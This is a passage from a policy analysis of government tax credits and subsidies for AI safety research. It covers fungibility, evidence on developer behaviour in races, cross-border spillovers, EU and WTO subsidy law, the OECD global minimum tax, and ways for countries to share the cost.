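Critics can also object that money is fungible. If the government pays for safety research that a developer had already planned, the developer can spend the money it saves on capability. A rule that every subsidized dollar must go to safety would not prevent this, because the developer could still shift its own money.

Two conditions must hold for this to happen. First, the subsidy must exceed the new safety research it produces:

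money freed = subsidy − new safety research

In the earlier example of a 20% volume-based credit, a $24 million subsidy led to $20 million of new research and freed $4 million. With the weakest response in that comparison, a $20.6 million subsidy led to only $2.8 million of new research and freed $17.8 million. An incremental credit with an accurate base frees nothing and leaves the developer with less money for capability, because the developer still pays 80 cents of every additional dollar. Relabeling can reverse this, since the government then pays for research that isn't new.

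Second, a shortage of money must be holding back the developer's capability research. If the developer can already raise enough to fund every project it considers worthwhile, the freed money will probably go to shareholders or into the bank. If it is short of chips and can't buy more at a reasonable price, extra money won't speed up its research much either. A smaller developer that turns down promising projects for lack of money is more likely to spend the freed money on capability research.

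Even then, the amounts would be small beside a frontier developer's budget, since $17.8 million is about 0.1% of what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its rate for the first half of 2026. Fungibility is a good reason to think that a volume-based credit would waste public money, but gives little reason to fear that it would noticeably speed up AI.

An auditor could check whether a subsidy freed money by subtracting the credit from a developer's safety spending. If the remainder is less than the developer would have spent on safety without the credit, the subsidy freed money. The auditor could then check whether that money went to capabilities by seeing if the developer's capability spending grew faster than that of similar developers that got no subsidy. There are so few developers that only a large difference would be convincing.

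### Evidence on what developers do

Individual safety methods can change how a model behaves, as Anthropic's training experiments showed. But no study appears to have shown that developers who spend more on safety deploy less dangerous systems or become more cautious about what they release. Without comparable figures for safety spending, such a study would be hard to do.

The experimental evidence suggests that whether a developer acts safely depends on its position in the race as well as the cost of safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who fell behind chose it more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. The game can't show how a company's board would act, but it illustrates a limit of the credit, which makes safety cheaper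 but doesn't reduce the disadvantage of falling behind.

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that audits could reduce risk by increasing safety work, but that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every developer's computing power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. A rule limiting every developer's capability research would cut the chance to about 6%, though development would take 69 months instead of 18.

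The accord is too recent to show whether Gan is right. A government that introduced a safety credit could collect better evidence by requiring claimants to report when they finish training each model, how long they test it, and what restrictions they place on its release. Officials could then see whether developers shortened their tests or lifted restrictions soon after a safety advance, and how much of the benefit they gave up to move faster.

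## Research benefits that cross borders, location rules and trade law

A country that pays for safety research can't keep all of the benefits at home. If a subsidized developer in California learns how to stop models from deceiving their users and publishes the method, developers in London and Beijing can use it too. American taxpayers would pay for the subsidy and would probably want some jobs in return. Governments therefore often subsidize research only within their own borders, even when the same work would be just as useful if done abroad.

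In the earlier example, a method for detecting deception needs a subsidy of about $4 million and brings rivals and the public $14 million in benefits. A government that counts only its own residents' gains should pay if at least 29% of those benefits stay in the country. If the benefits were split equally among ten countries, none would have a reason to pay alone, because it would spend $4 million to gain $1.4 million. If they split the cost, each would pay $400,000 for the same gain.

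The United States may well pass this test, because many of the leading developers and their customers are American. A smaller country with one or two developers probably would not, unless it also valued the jobs or the influence over how AI develops.

### What other firms gain

Economists have measured how much of the benefit of research goes beyond the firm that does it, but they know less about how much goes abroad. *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) distinguished two effects of a US firm's research on other firms. Firms that work on similar technology can learn from it, while firms that sell similar products can lose customers because of it, which economists call business stealing. The paper used changes in federal and state tax incentives to separate cause from effect. It found that the learning effect was much larger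 and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm.

To estimate who could learn from whom, they compared firms' patents:

closeness of firms i and j = (T_i · T_j) ÷ √[(T_i · T_i) × (T_j · T_j)]

Here T_i lists the share of firm i's patents in each technology class, and the dot means multiplying two lists class by class and adding the results. Closeness is 1 if two firms divide their patents among the classes in the same way, and 0 if they have no class in common. The research a firm might learn from is the sum of all other firms' accumulated research, weighted by closeness. A similar calculation with sales by industry identifies the firm's rivals.

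Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with data through 2015 and 1,985 firms. They estimated that additional research returns 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the firm, a ratio of about 4, compared with 3 in the earlier work. Part of the apparent learning effect may instead be good news that lifts a whole field at once. When the researchers looked only at changes in research that tax credits could explain, the link between other firms' research and a firm's market value shrank by two-thirds, although the effect on productivity hardly changed.

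These estimates cover American companies with patents, so they leave out harm to the public, and preventing that harm is a large part of the case for a safety subsidy. They are still relevant to who should receive one. Bloom and colleagues found that society benefits less from smaller firms' research because those firms tend to work in technological niches. But in several of the studies of credits and grants, small firms responded most strongly to the money. A large developer may add less research per dollar of subsidy, but more companies may be able to use it.

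Business stealing can also benefit one country without benefiting the world as a whole. If an American developer's more reliable model takes $2 million in profit from a French rival, the United States gains from the transfer but the world does not. A government that considered only the national interest would therefore favor safety work that wins customers for its own companies over work that helps everyone, which is nearly the opposite of what a safety credit is for.

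### Credits that draw research from elsewhere

By 2006, 32 US states offered research credits of their own, on top of the federal one, for research within the state. Wilson, in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009), used state data from 1981 to 2004 to find out whether these credits created research or moved it. Wilson related each state's company-funded research to its own user cost and to the average cost in other states, with more weight on nearby ones. The long-run estimates come to roughly

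% change in a state's research = −2.5 × % change in its own cost + 2.5 × % change in other states' cost.

If one state cuts the cost of doing research there by 10%, its research rises by about 25%. (Wilson's work is also cited for a much lower figure of about 7%.) If every state makes the same cut, the effect of each state's own cut is cancelled by the effect of the others' cuts, and no state gains research. Wilson calculates that raising a state's effective credit rate by one percentage point increases its research by 3–4% but reduces research elsewhere enough to leave the national total about the same. The results were similar when Wilson gave more weight to states with similar industries or patents instead of nearby states.

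The evidence that research moved is stronger than the evidence that the total stayed exactly the same. Wilson's estimate for the total was very imprecise when each year had its own nationwide effect, and became precise only when a steady trend and national economic output replaced those yearly effects. If the total never changed, a nationwide credit could work only by attracting research from abroad, which is hard to reconcile with the growth in research that Rao and others found. Wilson expects that multinationals, which do most American research, could move research between countries fairly easily, but had no data on this.

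A tax credit can move safety research to another country without making AI safer. Suppose a new American credit leads a developer to move a 30-person alignment team from Toronto to Boston. If the team does the same work and publishes as before, AI is about as safe as it was, but Canada has lost jobs and American taxpayers have paid for research that would have been done anyway.

The move does reduce safety if some of the researchers stay behind and leave the field, or if Canadian regulators lose people they relied on for advice. Knowledge may also spread less easily over long distances. Lucking and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lychagin and others, which found that geographic closeness matters for spillovers independently of technological similarity. Researchers in Toronto can read a published method within a day, but they may take longer to gain the practical experience of making it work.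 But the move could help if it gave the team better access to the developer's most capable models.

Governments lose more when they compete with tax credits. Suppose two countries each have $50 million of safety research a year, and companies won't change the total they spend. One country introduces a 20% volume-based credit, and $20 million of research moves there. If the other country matches the credit, the research moves back, and each government pays $10 million a year for the same $50 million of research it had at the start.

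### A French credit for research in France

Whether a country may limit its research tax credit to domestic research depends on where the country is. In the European Union, the drug company Laboratoires Fournier successfully challenged France's rule limiting its credit to research done in France.

At the time, the French credit paid 50% of the increase in a company's research spending over its average for the previous two years, but only for research in France. Fournier had hired research centers in several other EU countries and included their bills in its claims for 1995 and 1996. After an audit in 1998, the tax authority removed those costs and demanded more tax. Fournier sued in Dijon, and the court there asked the EU's highest court whether the French rule was legal.

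In *Laboratoires Fournier SA v Direction des vérifications nationales et internationales* (2005), the European Court of Justice ruled that France could not limit its research tax credit to research done in France. EU companies have the right to sell services in other member states, and research for a client is a service. The rule made French research cheaper for French companies, which put laboratories elsewhere in the EU at a disadvantage.

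France argued in its defense that a country may confine its tax rules to its own territory, but the judges replied that the precedent it cited concerned taxing resident and nonresident companies, not a benefit that depended on where a supplier worked. The tax authority also argued that the limit kept the tax system coherent. The judges accept that argument only when a tax break is directly linked to a later tax on the same person, as when a country allows a deduction for pension contributions and later taxes the pension. They saw no such link between a research credit and corporate tax in general.

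France also said it wanted to promote research. The judges agreed that this could be a legitimate aim, but noted that EU treaties were meant to remove tax obstacles to research across borders. Finally, France argued that officials couldn't properly check research done abroad. The judges allowed France to demand clear proof of the costs, but not to refuse in advance to look at it. The court had rejected a similar French rule in *Case C-254/97* (1999). That rule let drug companies deduct research costs from a levy only if the research took place in France.

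A French safety credit would therefore have to cover a project that a French developer commissioned from a laboratory in Germany. The judgment concerns research in other member states, so France would not have to cover the same work in Boston.

The United States can and does exclude all foreign research from its federal credit. But state credits raise much the same issue as Fournier's case. Wilson notes that the Supreme Court has said a state tax rule may be unconstitutional if it gives local business a direct commercial advantage over business from other states, and that several challenges to state tax credits were pending at the time.

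The European rule benefits safety research by letting a company hire the best laboratory in the EU without losing its credit. However, a government that can't promise jobs at home may find it harder to win political support for the subsidy.

### World trade rules

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed to limit subsidies that distort trade. The *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* defines a subsidy as a financial contribution from a government that benefits the recipient, and it gives tax credits as an example. A tax credit for AI safety research and a matched grant would both count as subsidies.

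The agreement restricts only "specific" subsidies, those that a government limits to certain companies or industries. A credit for "frontier AI developers" would clearly be specific. A credit for AI safety research in any industry would be easier to defend, especially if every company that met clear written conditions received it automatically. But if three developers collected 90% of the credit, another country could argue that the subsidy was specific in practice, despite its neutral wording. Giving officials wide discretion to choose projects would strengthen that argument.

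The WTO's subsidies agreement bans outright any subsidy that depends on exports or on the use of domestic goods instead of imported ones. Congress would have little reason to tie a safety credit to exports, but it might be tempted to require American-made chips for the experiments, which would break the ban on favoring domestic goods. That ban does not cover a rule that researchers must work in the United States, because it applies to goods, not labor.

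*Subsidies and Future PTAs*, a chapter on trade agreements, calls the remaining specific subsidies "actionable." These are legal unless they harm another WTO member, for instance by injuring one of its industries. The harmed country can bring a WTO case or charge a countervailing duty, an extra import duty meant to cancel the subsidy's effect.

Until the end of 1999, a government could pay up to 75% of the cost of industrial research, or 50% of the cost of development up to the first prototype, without risking a trade challenge. To be sure of this protection, it had to report the program to the WTO before starting it. The protection was due to last five years, and members did not renew it. A 25% safety credit would have been well within the limits. Such a credit now has no special protection, but it isn't banned.

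The agreement also covers AI only in part, because it is one of the WTO's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods*. A Brazilian company that uses an American model over the internet is buying a service, so Brazil has no shipment on which to charge a countervailing duty. The WTO's separate agreement on services has no comparable set of subsidy rules. It does require members to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones in sectors where they have promised to do so, which can limit their freedom to exclude foreign suppliers from a subsidy. The Alabama proposal's credit for customers would be easier to defend, since foreign developers could qualify.

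Trade rules could still apply to a safety credit when the research is used in physical products. If a carmaker claimed the credit for research on self-driving software and then exported the cars, a country with its own car industry could complain that the subsidy had made those cars cheaper. The complaint would be weak if the credit paid for new research that the carmaker published, because rivals could use the results too. It would be stronger if the carmaker would have done the research anyway, because it could then use the money to lower its prices.

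### What EU governments may pay

EU state aid law is stricter than WTO law and covers services as well as goods. A member state generally can't give selected companies an advantage that may distort competition and trade within the EU unless the European Commission allows it. A tax break available to every company on equal terms is not state aid. A general research credit can meet that condition, but a higher rate for AI safety research might not, because a company researching batteries would get less for similar spending.

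According to the European Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation* (2026), the regulation declares certain kinds of aid acceptable in advance if they meet set conditions, so governments can pay them quickly without individual approval.

One condition is that the aid has an "incentive effect," meaning that it changes what the company does. In practice, this is mostly a test of timing. A company usually has to apply for a grant before it starts the work. A tax credit generally qualifies if the law gives companies an automatic right to it and took effect before the project began. A developer that had already budgeted for a project could apply for a grant the day before starting and still pass, so the rule prevents payment for past research but does little to prevent subsidies for research that companies would have done anyway. The rule is stricter when a government gives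 a large company aid outside any general program. Officials must then see evidence that the aid will make the project substantially larger or faster.

The regulation also limits the share of a project's cost that the government can pay. The main limits depend on how close the research is to a product.

| Type of research | Large company | Large company that publishes widely | Small company that publishes widely |
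|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Industrial research | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Experimental development | 25% | 40% | 60% |

A study of how models represent ideas internally, with no product in view, could count as fundamental research. A project to build a working deception detector would more likely be industrial research. If the detector project cost $10 million and needed a subsidy of a little over $9 million to break even, as in an earlier example, the maximum subsidy would be too small. A developer that published its results could get at most $6.5 million if it were large and $8 million if it were small. The government could ask the Commission to approve a larger sum, but that takes time.

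The Commission is rewriting the regulation and opened a draft for comment from February 25 to April 23, 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission consultation on the draft new General Block Exemption Regulation* (2026). Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER* reports that the draft introduces a category called "applied research" and allows higher rates for small amounts of aid. Many AI startups have little equity left or have spent their cash on developing a product. The draft would help some young companies that the current rules exclude for these reasons, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils overhaul of state aid rules to streamline competition safeguards*.

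The Guild, a network of research universities, was still responding to the draft in late October. In *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe's innovation capacity* (2026), it asked the Commission to treat companies founded on university research as a separate category. That could help small groups that build safety tools, but not a frontier developer.

### The 15% minimum tax

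A large multinational may also lose part of a safety credit to the global minimum tax. Under rules that countries negotiated through the OECD, a multinational with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on its profits in each country where it operates. For each country, the rules compare

effective tax rate = taxes counted ÷ income counted.

If a company's effective tax rate is below 15%, it owes a top-up tax. The original rules treated a refundable credit as income if the government had to pay out any unused amount within four years. They treated an ordinary nonrefundable credit as a reduction in tax, which lowers the effective rate much more.

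Suppose a developer earns $1 billion in a country with a 15% corporate tax, so it owes $150 million before a $50 million safety credit. If the credit is nonrefundable, the developer's tax falls to $100 million and its effective rate to 10%, and the top-up tax cancels the whole $50 million benefit. If the credit is refundable, the developer's tax still counts as $150 million, but its income rises to $1.05 billion. Its effective rate is then 14.3%, and it owes a top-up of only $7.5 million.

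The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) sets out rules that narrow this gap from 2026. A company can choose to add certain credits back to the taxes it has paid, up to a cap. The cap is normally 5.5% of its payroll in the country or of the yearly depreciation of its buildings and equipment there, whichever is greater. The company can instead choose a cap of 1% of the value of those assets. It can also treat part of a refundable credit this way, and that part then no longer counts as income.

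If the developer has a payroll of $400 million and depreciation of $30 million, its cap is $30 million. The table leaves out an exemption for part of the profit, which would reduce the top-up taxes.

| Credit and rules | Taxes counted | Income counted | Effective rate | Top-up tax | Credit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonrefundable, original rules | $100 million | $1,000 million | 10.0% | $50 million | $0 |
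| Refundable, original rules | $150 million | $1,050 million | 14.3% | $7.5 million | $42.5 million |
| Nonrefundable, 2026 rules | $130 million | $1,000 million | 13.0% | $20 million | $30 million |
| Refundable, 2026 rules | $150 million | $1,020 million | 14.7% | $3 million | $47 million |

With a cap of $50 million or more, the developer would keep the whole credit in either form. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* calls this a fundamental departure from the earlier preference for refundable credits. PwC's *Substance-based tax incentive safe harbour for Pillar Two Groups* (2026) notes that each country still has to write the change into its own law.

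The cap favors developers that own their chips. Chips worth $10 billion that wear out over five years produce $2 billion of depreciation a year, far more than any likely safety credit. A developer that rents computing power would generally have to use its payroll to calculate the cap, and 5.5% of payroll may not be much.

The conditions also require a safety credit to be generally available, with no official discretion over any critical part of it. Officials may certify a project before it starts, as long as they apply published criteria and calculate the final credit from actual spending. An agency could probably meet this condition by checking projects against a list of eligible problems, but probably not by choosing its favorite proposals. Spending from before the credit took effect doesn't count, so the 2010 credit for medical research would have failed for its first year. The OECD also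 plans to exclude credits that governments use to refund companies' top-up tax.

Before the January changes, the rules let one country tax a company more because of low taxes in another, so an American research credit could in principle have raised a developer's tax bill abroad. From 2026, companies headquartered in a country whose own minimum taxes are strong enough can opt out of those cross-border charges. Baker McKenzie (2026) confirms that American groups qualify, and RSM (2026) reports that no other country met the conditions as of January 5. When Congress decides whether to make a safety credit refundable, it can therefore consider developers' losses without worrying that foreign governments will offset the credit with higher taxes.

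American developers still owe top-up tax on their local profits in any country that charges it domestically. The effect would be small in Britain, where the 25% corporate tax leaves room for credits worth 10% of profits before the rate falls to 15%. The top-up tax matters more in low-tax countries. The OECD plans to review the arrangement by 2029, so a government that designs a credit around the American exemption can't be sure the exemption will last.

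### Sharing the cost

None of these rules requires the countries that benefit from safety research to help pay for it. The most direct way to share the cost is a joint fund, like the one behind the Alignment Project, which has Canadian and Australian government partners. But countries, like developers, have a reason to let others pay for results that everyone can read.

A conditional pledge can reduce this problem. In the example of ten countries, each could promise $400,000 on condition that all ten sign. A country that refused would save $400,000 but lose the $1.4 million benefit, so it would do better to sign. However, a single government could block the funding by refusing. If the pledges took effect with eight signatures, each of the eight would pay $500,000 and still gain $900,000 overall. The other two countries could then benefit without paying, which is acceptable if it gets the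 research done, but every government would hope to be one of the two.

Governments would also argue over where the fund spends its money. If each insists on getting back as much research as it paid for, the fund has to pass over a better team in one country to support a weaker one in another. Choosing the best proposals from anywhere, as the Alignment Project does, would be more efficient but harder to defend to voters in a country whose researchers win nothing.

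Countries could instead recognize one another's certificates for safety projects. If a developer ran a $10 million project, half in San Francisco and half in London, one review would support a claim in each country, and a shared register would prevent the developer from claiming the same costs twice. Within the EU, the certificate could also serve as the proof of foreign research that, since the Fournier case, governments must be willing to consider.

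Under mutual recognition, developers might apply to whichever country had the most lenient reviewers. The partner countries could limit this by auditing a sample of one another's approvals and refusing certificates from an agency with too many errors. They would also have to trust one another with sensitive plans. Even if mutual recognition worked well, it would mainly save paperwork. The United States would still pay for research in San Francisco and Britain for research in London, while other countries got the findings for free.

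A government can make open publication a condition of the credit without a treaty. The EU's extra 15 percentage points of aid for industrial research that is published widely are a precedent. Other countries share the benefit of published research but not its cost, so requiring publication is most attractive to a country that would gain enough to pay for the research alone. This makes it a sensible place for the United States to start. Smaller countries would do better to put their money into a joint fund that publishes its results.

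Contributing governments will still want something for their money that others don't get. Giving them votes on which problems the fund studies would be better than giving them exclusive access to the findings. Withholding the findings would leave other countries' models less safe, and the contributors' own citizens might use those models or suffer from an accident involving them. With a vote, a country worried about AI systems that handle its own language badly, for example, would have a reason to join even if it could read every paper for free.
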